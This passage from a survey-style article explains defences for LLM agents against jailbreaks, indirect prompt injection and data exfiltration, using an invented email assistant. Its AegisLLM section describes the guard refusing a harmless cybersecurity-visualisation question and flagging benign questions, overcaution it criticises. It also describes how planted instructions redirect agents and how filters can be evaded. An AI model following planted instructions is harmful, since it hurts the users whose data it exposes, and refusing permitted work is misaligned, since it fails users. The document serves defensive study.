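# Adaptive agentic guardrails against prompt injection, jailbreaking and data exfiltration

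## Three kinds of attack and what an agentic guardrail does

An LLM application is software that passes text to a large language model (LLM) and uses the output, such as a shop's support chatbot or a program that reads invoices and fills in a ledger. Many such applications give the model access to private data and let it act through tool calls. In a tool call, the model writes a request to run an outside function, such as sending an email or querying a database, and ordinary software around the model runs it. An agent is an LLM that uses tools in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again until it finishes the task. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides a full cycle of the loop into eight stages, from reading the request to reviewing the result, and notes that simple agents skip the planning and the review.

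People attack these applications in three main ways. Users get the model to break its developer's rules, outsiders plant instructions in material the model will read, and either group may try to extract private data. These attacks are possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched document reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by their source. A guardrail is a check outside the main model that can allow, change, pause or block an input, an action or an output. In an agentic guardrail, one or more language-model components reason about what to allow, often in separate roles.

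### One email assistant, attacked three ways

In an invented example, Nadia, an accountant, uses an email assistant that her company buys from a software firm. The assistant can read her mailbox, search her company's shared files and send mail in her name. When she asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the model issues a tool call to fetch the messages, receives them as a tool result and writes the summary.

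Suppose the firm's rules forbid the assistant from writing messages that impersonate a bank, but Nadia rewords her request for one until the model complies. This is a jailbreak, an attack in which the user works against the developer and all the hostile text is in the user's own messages.

In an indirect prompt injection, Nadia does nothing wrong. A stranger sends her a message containing instructions meant for the assistant. When she asks for her summary, the assistant fetches the message, which puts the stranger's text in the model's input beside her request. If the model follows those instructions, the assistant may delete mail, send mail or slant the summary, all with Nadia's permissions and without the stranger logging in to anything.

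Data exfiltration is the movement of private data to someone not entitled to it. The term describes the result of an attack, whatever the method. Through an injection, the stranger's message might lead the assistant to forward unpaid invoices to an outside address. Through a jailbreak, a temporary worker with his own login might talk the assistant into showing him payroll files that its rules keep from him. A guard that recognises only one method leaves the data exposed to the other.

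### How sources use the words

Sources differ on where one kind of attack ends and another begins. A common reference is the Top 10 for LLM Applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a software security non-profit. It defines prompt injection broadly, as input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. According to a summary of the new edition by Respan (2026), a testing-tool vendor, the list splits injection into direct and indirect forms and treats jailbreaking as direct injection that aims to make the model violate its safety rules.

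Willison, who popularised the term "prompt injection", uses it more narrowly, to mean the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one input. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) uses different definitions, in which both direct injection and jailbreaking come from an authenticated user. A direct injection conflicts with the developer's constraints, for example by demanding that the system reveal hidden instructions, while a jailbreak pursues a goal that no context would permit, such as help with a biological weapon.

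Some of these choices affect benchmark results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) counts only manipulating a prompt to evade safety policy as jailbreaking, and it measures how much worse a system behaves when testers transform a plain harmful request. A system that already answers the plain request has little room to get worse, so it can show a small jailbreak effect and still be unsafe.

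The simplest definitions distinguish these attacks by who is involved. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to break its developer's rules. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the application or its user. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if someone plants it in content the model reads. Direct injection and jailbreaking overlap a good deal under these definitions because the user is the attacker in both, whereas in indirect injection the user is honest.

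The OWASP list covers more than these attacks:

| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Category | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intent |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaching an unauthorised channel |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
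| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | Compromised models, adapters and hosting platforms |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Tampering with data for training, tuning or retrieval |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that brings cost, outages or model theft |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | Wrong output credible enough to influence a decision |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | Extraction of hidden instructions and tool descriptions |
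| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the similarity search that selects what a model reads |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Passing model output to other software without validation |

Sensitive information disclosure includes accidental exposure as well as exfiltration by an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the typical case as an accident in which someone enters personal or financial data into a model that later exposes it to other users. Besides the assistant's reply, data can leak through tool-call arguments, logs and even response timing, according to Respan. Excessive agency matters because it determines how much a successful injection can do. A standard example is an assistant that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send from it.

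### Willison's three-part combination

That example is close to what Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate outward. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft by a third party. Nadia's assistant gets all three from one mailbox, because her correspondence is private, strangers can email her, and the assistant can send email.

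This particular theft fails if any one of the three is missing. Without private data, there is nothing worth stealing. Without untrusted content, the stranger's instructions never reach the model, and without an outward channel, the model may follow them but cannot send the data out. Closing that channel takes more than disabling the "send" function, because a tool that loads a web image, or a reply containing a link for Nadia to click, can also carry data to an outside server. Willison reports that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by restricting the outward route.

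The rule only addresses data theft. It doesn't stop a message from making the assistant delete Nadia's invoices, which requires no outward channel, or prevent a jailbreak, which requires no third party. It is also impractical for an email assistant, which is of little use if it can't read strangers' mail or reply to it. Guardrails are attractive because they are meant to let the assistant keep all three capabilities while restricting how it uses them. Willison doubts that they can do this reliably because of their error rates, which are discussed below.

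### Where a guardrail can sit and how it can respond

A guardrail can check the user's input, a tool call the model proposes, the result of that call, or the final output, and the same message from a stranger looks quite different at each point.

| Checkpoint | Material to check | What it can stop for Nadia's assistant | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | The user's request | A request for a forged bank notice | A stranger's message, which has not arrived yet |
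| Tool result | Fetched messages and files | Instructions planted in a message | Planted text that reads like ordinary business mail |
| Proposed tool call | Function, arguments and often the history | Forwarding invoices to an unknown address | Harm that needs no tool, such as a slanted summary |
| Final output | The reply, before the user gets it | A link with private data packed into it | Actions the assistant has already taken |

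*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) classifies checks on user input and tool results as input guardrails, and checks on tool calls and replies as output guardrails. Output guardrails can catch attacks that look harmless in the input and become malicious only in the resulting action. But they take more time and computation, because they must wait for the model's output and process more data.

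Real designs divide the checks more finely. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has eight interception points, which add checks before and after each call to the model and at the start and end of a session. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* also defines hooks through which agent platforms let outside policies control an agent while it runs. Microsoft's worked example is an email agent that must not write to people outside the organisation. Before each call to the sending function, the software passes the recipient's address to a fixed rule, which denies any external address. The rule does not detect injections, so it blocks the message whether Nadia or a stranger prompted it.

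But this policy also stops Nadia from answering a customer. A less blunt policy has to take into account what has happened so far. Microsoft gives the example of a messaging credential that is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. Its specification therefore lets the application supply earlier tool calls, data sensitivity and approval status along with the action under review. Computer security has long called the ideal version of such a check a reference monitor, which is a component that checks every action against a policy before it takes effect and that the system being checked can neither bypass nor alter. Telling the assistant to be careful in its instructions doesn't meet that definition, because those instructions sit in the same stream of text as the attacker's message.

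After checking a step, a guardrail can allow it, return feedback so the agent can correct itself, ask the user, or block it. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), the guard receives the agent's current plan and proposed call, then allows the call, blocks it or sends back a correction. If the agent uses up its retries without fixing the problem, the guard permanently blocks the call and sends a human an alert with the full history. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) separates asking the user from refusing, on the grounds that guards with only two verdicts send every unclear case to the user.

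Asking the user to confirm an action helps only when the user isn't the attacker. Nadia knows whether she meant to forward those invoices, so asking her is a good defence against a stranger's message, provided she reads the question. In a jailbreak, she is the attacker, so she will approve the action.

### Agentic guardrails, guarded agents and adaptation

The phrase "agent guardrail" can mean a guardrail placed around an agent or one made of agents. *ToolSafe* (2026) treats guardrails for language models, guardrails for agents and "guardrail agents" as separate lines of work. Microsoft's rule about external recipients, for example, guards an agent but contains no language model, while a panel of language-model reviewers could guard a chatbot that has no tools.

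Reasoning components can handle questions that a fixed rule handles badly, such as whether Nadia's request implied this message to this supplier. But they are slower, and according to *ToolSafe*, the reasoning pipelines of two earlier guards, ShieldAgent and AGrail, are too slow to check each tool call as it happens. A language model that judges the stranger's message also has to read the same hostile text as the assistant, which makes the guard a second target.

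*MAS-Guard* (2026) divides the work among three specialised reviewers that run in parallel. Its component for individual agents intercepts user inputs, tool calls, tool results and responses, and selects which reviewers to use for each event. One reviewer looks for injection in what the user typed, and another looks for it in tool results. For any action that would change something, the third assesses whether the user's intent and the context support it.

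An adaptive guardrail changes after it is built, as people or an automated process revise its prompts, rules, memory or weights in response to new attacks or errors. A static guardrail stays the same. *MAS-Guard* makes these revisions in rounds. An optimising agent studies the guard's errors, proposes changes to the guard's prompts and tests them on a separate set of examples. *SAFETY SENTRY* describes AGrail as adapting its rules online, while in use. Revision in rounds leaves time to test a change before it affects anyone. Online revision can react faster, but the guardrail may learn from text that an attacker wrote.

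"Adaptive" also describes attackers. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes the attack to get past it. A guardrail's ability to adapt is not evidence that it can withstand such an attacker.

### Measuring a guardrail, and the problem of rare attacks

Three measures recur in the literature. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts or scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. False refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the system wrongly blocks or refuses. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the system completes when no attack is present. Attack success rate means little without one of the other two, because a guard that blocks everything reduces it to zero.

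The rate of false refusals can differ a lot from the utility lost to them. If a guard wrongly stops 1% of harmless steps, about 11% of twelve-step tasks fail, assuming the errors are independent and each one ends the task. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) advises developers to measure false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs, because false alarms on ordinary prose do not predict them, and to calculate how many tasks those on tool outputs would block.

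Attack success rates also depend on whether they are measured per attempt or per attacker. A vendor's catch rate is naturally measured per attempt, but an attacker can try more than once. If a guard stops 95% of attempts, again assuming independence, an attacker who tries twenty times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once. This is one way to read Willison's remark that 95% is a failing grade in web security.

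Even an accurate guard can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an application receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its guard catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate requests. The guard raises 950 true alarms and 9,990 false ones (1% of 999,000 legitimate requests), so only about 9% of its alarms are real.

In general, if attacks make up a share *p* of requests, and the guard flags a share *r* of attacks and a share *f* of legitimate requests, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Improving the catch rate barely helps, because even a guard that caught every attack would have a precision of about 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the guard would have to flag just under 0.1% of legitimate requests instead of 1%.

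Real detectors behave much like the hypothetical one. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates the precision of injection detectors at several ratios of harmless to hostile inputs. For a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa, precision is 89% when one input in ten is an injection, 43% when one in a hundred is, and 7% when one in a thousand is, the ratio in the example above.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) finds the same collapse in detectors that examine an agent's whole sequence of actions. One has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it ranks a random attack above a random non-attack about 88% of the time. When 2% of the sequences are attacks and its threshold is set to catch about 80% of them, it produces 12.2 false alerts for each true one. But at the same attack rate, more than half the alerts from a simple detector based on word frequencies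 are genuine. False alerts also depend heavily on the kind of harmless traffic. The first detector flags 12% of ordinary sequences but 39% of "hard negatives", the harmless cases most easily mistaken for attacks.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the guard responds. If it returns feedback, the agent may only have to rephrase a tool call. If it blocks, 9,990 legitimate requests fail. If it asks users for approval, they face 9,990 unnecessary questions and may start approving without looking.

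### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single type of study settles whether a guardrail works. A formal argument can establish what holds for every possible attack, given stated assumptions about the system, but whether a particular product meets those assumptions is a separate question of fact.

Most of the evidence comes from benchmark experiments, many of which use static benchmarks, tests whose attacks were fixed before the defence was tried. Static benchmarks are useful for comparing how many of these attacks each guard stops and how much it reduces benign utility. They are much less informative about an attacker who adapts. *Passing the Test You Trained On* describes its own detection rates as upper bounds for this reason, while noting that its false-alarm results do not depend on the attacker. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating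 Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers and found 3.9 on attacks for every one on defences. They also warn that journals and conferences favour positive results, which may inflate the reported effectiveness of defences.

Tests by adaptive attackers measure how much protection remains once the attacker knows the design, which a static benchmark cannot do. A successful attack proves that the tested version can be broken, while a failed one shows only that those attackers did not break it in the time they had.

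Production measurements, taken from systems in real use, can supply the quantities that the precision formula needs and that laboratories have to assume, above all how rare attacks are and how often the guard stops honest users. But attacks that nobody notices are recorded as normal traffic.

Incident reports show that an attack has happened outside the laboratory and which route it took. They cannot give a rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed or went unreported. This limitation affected the 2026 OWASP ranking. Respan reports that the project sorted 6,639 incidents and gave them a quarter of the weight, with a vote of practitioners supplying the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. The OWASP text, as Infosecurity Magazine quotes it, explains that "teams fight injection hard", so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may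 well be right, but the count would also be low if successful injections were uncommon.

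## What formal arguments say a guardrail can guarantee

Databases once had a problem much like prompt injection. Websites pasted visitors' text into database queries, and a visitor who typed a fragment of query language could change what the query did. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the structure of the query first and the database treats the visitor's text as a value. This works because a query language has a grammar that lets a parser tell commands from values. Natural language has no such grammar, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

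Developers can put delimiters around a fetched document, label it as data or warn the model about it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls these practices useful but says they create no hard security boundary. The markers are tokens in the same stream as the document, so an attacker can imitate them.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the word "send" becomes the same list whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. If a detector sees only such a representation, and trusted and untrusted sources are equally common, the lowest error rate it can reach in telling them apart is ½(1 − *TV*). Here *TV*, the total variation distance, runs from 0, when the two sources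 produce identical distributions, to 1, when the distributions never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, the best possible detector is still wrong 1% of the time. Training also covers only finitely many of the endless ways to encode a message. The paper concludes that nothing inside the model can guarantee that its decisions about tools and refusals depend only on what a message means.

The argument is weaker for whole passages than for single tokens. Deeper in the network, each representation also reflects position and context, and the paper assumes, but does not prove, that the two sources overlap there. Its security property is very strict, since any change in the probability of a tool call counts as a violation, even if it does not help an attacker. By contrast, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) leaves open whether anyone can achieve the separation. The theorem does not apply to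 systems in which something outside the model authorises the tool calls.

### Limits on filters

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives three early arguments that a separate filter can't be relied on to catch what the model misses. The first applies to models that write code. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can always decide correctly whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property, such as being malware. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so the second argument covers outputs of limited length. Suppose the model will apply any reversible encoding the user requests, and the user can undo it. Any harmless-looking reply might then be an encoded forbidden one, so a filter without access to the encoding must block everything or pass everything. This argument depends heavily on the premise that an encoded text is as forbidden as the original.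 Third, users can request harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble the forbidden whole themselves, which gets past any filter that checks one reply at a time.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out exactly when a perfect output guard can exist. They assume a model that can produce any finite string and a policy that is a fixed set of forbidden strings. A perfect guard blocks every forbidden string and lets all others through. Such a guard is possible exactly when the policy is decidable, which means that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer about whether a string is forbidden. That algorithm can serve as the guard. Conversely, a perfect guard can be turned into such an algorithm, which runs the model on one combination of prompt and random seed after another until it produces the string to be classified, then applies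 the guard. The search always ends because the model can produce any finite string.

An algorithm can always check an output against a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it does harm when run. Any guard enforcing a ban on harmful programs, even a guard that is a language model, therefore errs on infinitely many strings. These errors can still be rare. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error rate, and that perfect guards remain possible for outputs of limited length. They recommend that rules about meaning specify a tolerated error rate for a stated use and adversary.

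A guardrail that is possible in principle may still take too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), constructs a model that solves time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve, and follows the instructions hidden inside them. If the cryptography is sound, a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish prompts that hide harmful instructions this way from harmless ones. The paper also describes a setting in which output filters fail even with more computing time than the model, because the harm is hard to recognise in the text itself.

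The authors concede that their model is contrived, so the theorem doesn't show that any commercial model can be attacked in this way, but they argue that contrived flaws in cryptography have often foreshadowed real thefts. The proof about prompts matters for agentic guardrails because it relies on the guard having less computing power than the model, and developers like to check a large model with a small guard. The proof doesn't apply to a guard as capable as the model, but then somebody has to make sure that the guard itself is trustworthy.

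*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) examines wrappers that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. According to the paper, no such wrapper can at once leave safe prompts unchanged, treat similar prompts similarly and make every result safe. The proof uses a series of safe prompts that come closer and closer to the danger threshold. Because the wrapper leaves each one unchanged, by continuity it must also leave unchanged the prompt exactly at the threshold, which does not count as safe. Showing that some clearly unsafe prompts also survive requires a further assumption about how steeply danger rises near that point. The proofs are computer-checked, but the result covers much less than the subtitle, "Why Prompt Injection Defense Wrappers Fail?", suggests. By the paper's own account, it excludes classifiers that reject prompts, output filters and human review, and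 so most of the guardrails in use.

Formal methods can also test a particular guard. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to detect toxic text and recorded the internal representations of 10,000 toxic prompts. They drew boxes around these points and calculated the lowest toxicity score each classifier could give anywhere inside a box. For all three classifiers, some points in the boxes scored as harmless. The researchers could not turn those points back into text, and there may be no prompt that produces them. The classifiers therefore failed certification, which is less serious than a demonstrated bypass.

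### Enforcing a policy outside the model

These limits mostly apply to judging text by its meaning, and a rule about actions can avoid them. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor that sees every action and can block it beforehand can perfectly enforce any policy whose set of forbidden action sequences is decidable. "Send no mail outside the company" is such a policy, because the software only has to compare an address with a list.

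In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson set out three requirements for a reference monitor: it must check every access, be tamperproof, and be small enough to verify. For Nadia's email assistant, the first requirement covers every route by which data can leave, including tools that load web images. A language model used as the judge does badly on the third requirement, since nobody can verify how it will respond to every message.

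Kenneth Biba's integrity model of 1977 provides a rule for such a monitor to enforce. A program that reads data less trustworthy than itself drops to the level of that data, and a program may not write to anything above its own level. Applied to agents, this means that a model that has read untrusted text may not authorise a consequential action. Suppose Nadia asks for a summary of her morning's mail:

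1. Her request enters the model's context, which the software labels as trusted.
2. The model calls the mail-reading tool, and the software labels the stranger's message as untrusted.
3. The message joins the context, whose label drops to untrusted.
4. The model follows the planted instruction and proposes to email her invoices to an outside address. The proposed call inherits the untrusted label.
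5. The policy allows only trusted calls to send mail, so the monitor refuses.

The monitor doesn't need to detect whether the message was an injection, so clever wording doesn't help the stranger. But the rule also blocks legitimate requests. If Nadia had asked the assistant to send the summary to her manager, the monitor would have blocked that too.

### How CaMeL, FIDES and Progent work

A system can reduce this drawback by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. In Willison's Dual LLM pattern (2023), a privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's output only by variable name, and ordinary software fills in the contents when a tool runs. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) identifies CaMeL and FIDES as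 implementations of this pattern.

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, the privileged model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send today's schedule to their boss. The model writes three steps: read the calendar, have another model format the entries, and email the result to the boss. CaMeL runs such programs in its own interpreter, which tags each value with its origin and permitted readers and checks the tags before each tool call. Text planted in the calendar can change the body of the email, but it can't add a step or a recipient. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in tool results, compared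 with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model plan as it goes. FIDES labels each piece of data by whether its source is trusted and who may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text drawn from both. Before each tool call, ordinary software applies policies built from two rules: only a trusted call may take a consequential action, and data may go only to its permitted readers.

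When a tool returns data that would lower the context's label, FIDES stores that data in a variable. To send Nadia's manager a summary, the planner asks a quarantined model to summarise the hidden messages, then sends the resulting variable without reading it. The recipient and the decision to send both come from Nadia's request, so the call remains trusted. When a task depends on what a message says, such as adding a meeting to the calendar if someone has proposed one, FIDES can limit the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer, on the theory that a single bit is unlikely to carry an injection.

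The FIDES evaluation used AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The task columns give the percentage of ordinary tasks completed with no attack.

| Planner | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policy | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with policy | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
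| FIDES, with policy | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The paper reports that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the ordinary planner under the same policy. But compared with the unprotected agent, average completion across the four task groups falls from about 84% to 50%. A better model recovers some of the loss, with OpenAI's o1 raising completion of the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

The finding of zero successful injections is less informative than it looks. Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted every data field that any AgentDojo attack uses, which guaranteed that the labels were right. AgentDojo's own scoring still counted three successful attacks, which they discounted after inspecting them. They also left the restricted answers out of the version they tested, so these results don't test the one-bit idea.

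Shi, He and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Progent*, which doesn't track where data came from. Instead, it limits the agent to the tool calls that the current task needs:

1. A language model turns the user's request into rules, such as "search mail, but only for this sender and subject".
2. Ordinary software checks each tool call against the rules and blocks anything that they do not allow.
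3. After a tool returns a result, the language model may propose new rules.
4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. If they don't, the change takes effect automatically. If they do, it needs approval.

This guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval. If a stranger's message leads the rule-writing model to allow mail to an outside address, the solver flags the expansion, however persuasive the message was.

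With GPT-4o in both roles, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while roughly maintaining utility. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs, however, Progent was set to approve every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the formal guarantee gave no protection. The 1.0% mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, the rate on AgentDojo fell to 0%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had fairly little to do.

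These headline figures all come from static benchmarks. Narisetty and colleagues have since tested Progent with an attack designed to target it. Their results are with the other adaptive tests below.

### Trade-offs between designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They propose making agents less general so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input cannot trigger a consequential action. Their six design patterns differ in how much generality is lost.

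| Pattern | Restriction | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading untrusted data | Change what those calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
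| Dual LLM | The model with tools handles untrusted text only as variables | Falsify the contents of a variable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a full program in advance | Change the data that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the first step, such as a database query |

"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" considers plan-then-execute, Dual LLM and code-then-execute for an email and calendar assistant. An action selector would be safer, but it couldn't summarise the user's mail because it would never see it. Plan-then-execute allows the summary, but its fixed plan can't respond to an unexpected message that needs urgent action.

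Progent is also easier to install than CaMeL, because developers can place it between an existing agent and its tools instead of rebuilding the agent. Progent can check that a recipient's address is on the approved list, but unlike CaMeL, it can't check whether a stranger's message led the model to choose that address.

### What the guarantees leave out

These guarantees assume an honest user. Costa and colleagues treat the user's messages as trusted, and Shi and colleagues assume that the request is benign. If Nadia asks for a forged bank notice, her request has a trusted label and the reply needs no tool call, so neither design stops it. That leaves the model's training and filters, with the limits described above, to stop jailbreaks that produce harmful text for a willing user. The same gap can harm an honest user when a planted instruction distorts a summary. The CaMeL paper explicitly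 excludes such harms from its goals.

The guarantees also depend on correct labels. If Nadia copies an attacker's text from a web page into her request, the software labels that text as hers. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might upgrade a document to trusted after an injection detector clears it. This would make the agent more useful, but the guarantee would then be no more reliable than the detector.

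Side channels are another gap. FIDES controls the direct copying of secrets, a property called explicit secrecy, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's behaviour. If an assistant books a large meeting room only when a confidential file mentions a merger, the booking reveals the merger. Timing and the size of network messages can leak information too. Preventing inference from the agent's choices would essentially mean forbidding publicly visible actions after the agent had read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side channels against its own system.

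Finally, a monitor enforces its policy even if the policy is bad. In Progent, a language model writes the rules, and a vague request may lead it to write rules that are too broad from the start. The solver can't detect this because it compares new rules with old ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that hostile tool results may cause the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver will flag the change but can't determine whether the task needs it, so that decision falls to a user who may approve without looking. Even perfect rules permit some harm. An attacker who persuades the agent to book one legitimate hotel instead of another needs no extra permission, and Shi and colleagues excluded two attacks of this kind from their tests.

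### Whether a partial guarantee is worth having

The usual reply is that partial guarantees are valuable where a wrong action is harmful or hard to reverse. Costa and colleagues give banking and medicine as examples. Repeated attempts are likely to get past a filter eventually, as the earlier calculation showed, but a correct rule against paying unknown accounts blocks every attempt. The company also knows which losses it has ruled out, and can concentrate its detectors and human reviewers on the rest. Pant and colleagues draw a comparison with buffer overflows, an older flaw in which programs run an attacker's data as code. Containing them took about three decades of partial defences, none of which was sufficient alone.

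This is a good argument for rules that barely reduce task completion, such as a fixed list of payees. It is harder to apply to FIDES as tested, because even in banking, completion fell from 98.8% for the unprotected agent to 52.5% with FIDES. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, such as to pay a bill, which the policy is meant to prevent. Asking the user to approve each payment would restore the lost tasks, but it would also bring back the problem of tired users who approve everything. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like these the deepest open problem for these designs, because nobody has a principled account of which ones can be made secure.

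## Benchmark tests against jailbreaks and disclosure: AegisLLM

Rules about tool calls do little against jailbreaks, so a defence has to judge the text itself. In April 2025, Cai, Shabihi and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory proposed in *AegisLLM* to give this job to several cooperating language-model components. They call the design adaptive because software can revise the components' prompts from labelled examples without retraining any model.

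Cai and colleagues tested AegisLLM against jailbreaks and on "unlearning", which means making a model behave as if it had never learned certain facts. Unlearning was the system's original purpose. They credit the starting idea to Ken Liu, who had proposed a system of several models that would mimic unlearning. They later extended it to other risks.

### How a request moves through the system

AegisLLM has four components, which can all use the same underlying model with different instructions:

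1. The orchestrator compares the user's request with a written policy and marks it safe or unsafe, giving a short reason.
2. Unsafe requests go to the deflector. Safe ones go to the responder, an ordinary model that writes an answer.
3. The evaluator checks the answer against the policy before the user sees it. If the answer passes, the user receives it.
4. If the evaluator flags the answer, the request goes back to the orchestrator along with that finding. On this second pass, the orchestrator marks the request unsafe and sends it to the deflector.
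5. The deflector refuses. In the tested version it contains no language model, and returns either a fixed apology or, for a multiple-choice question, a random option.

The system therefore guards the user's input and the final output. A harmless request takes three model calls instead of one, and a request takes four if the evaluator flags its answer.

The second check is useful because some requests look harmless until a model answers them. Cai and colleagues say the evaluator reads both the question and the answer, but their published code gives it only the answer. The evaluator could therefore miss a reply that is harmful only in context, such as a bare "yes".

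Most of the system's behaviour depends on the policy text. The jailbreak policy requires the components to flag only content that directly promotes or assists harm, and to allow research and education. But they must always flag attempts to get around safety rules, such as assigning the model a new persona or encoding the request. The unlearning policy is just a list of topics or names.

### A harmless question that the system refuses

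Cai and colleagues illustrate the second pass with a user who asks for good ways to visualise the stages of a cybersecurity incident. The orchestrator classifies the question as related to cybersecurity but posing no risk, and lets it through. The responder suggests the Cyber Kill Chain, a framework that divides an attack into stages, and describes several of them. The evaluator flags this answer because it sets out the framework's core stages. The orchestrator then reverses its decision, and the deflector returns an apology for being unable to provide information about exploits or vulnerabilities.

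This looks like a false refusal, although the paper presents it as a subtle leak that the system caught. The user didn't ask for an exploit, the Kill Chain is a standard framework that defenders learn, and the answer would hardly help anyone break into a computer.

The cause is probably the breadth of the hazardous-knowledge policy, which lists "background knowledge" and "reconnaissance" under cybersecurity and "general knowledge" under chemical security. An evaluator that applied this list faithfully would have to flag the answer, so a more capable evaluator would not fix the problem.

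Sample decisions in the appendix show the same breadth. One optimised orchestrator flagged a question about checking an acid's concentration in a home laboratory. It also flagged a question about what number a short program returns, on the grounds that understanding code is crucial for finding vulnerabilities. Both questions came from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, so both flags counted as correct.

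### How DSPy revises the prompts

Cai and colleagues built the components with DSPy, a toolkit for programs that make several language-model calls. A developer specifies what each component receives and returns, and the software searches for a prompt that performs well on a chosen measure (*DSPy*, 2023). It can change both the instructions and the demonstrations (example inputs paired with outputs).

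The AegisLLM paper describes this search in the language of reinforcement learning. The state is the current prompt and its performance, an action is a change to the prompt, and the reward depends on how many labelled requests the component classifies correctly. In practice, the researchers used a simpler method called MIPRO, which *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024) introduced:

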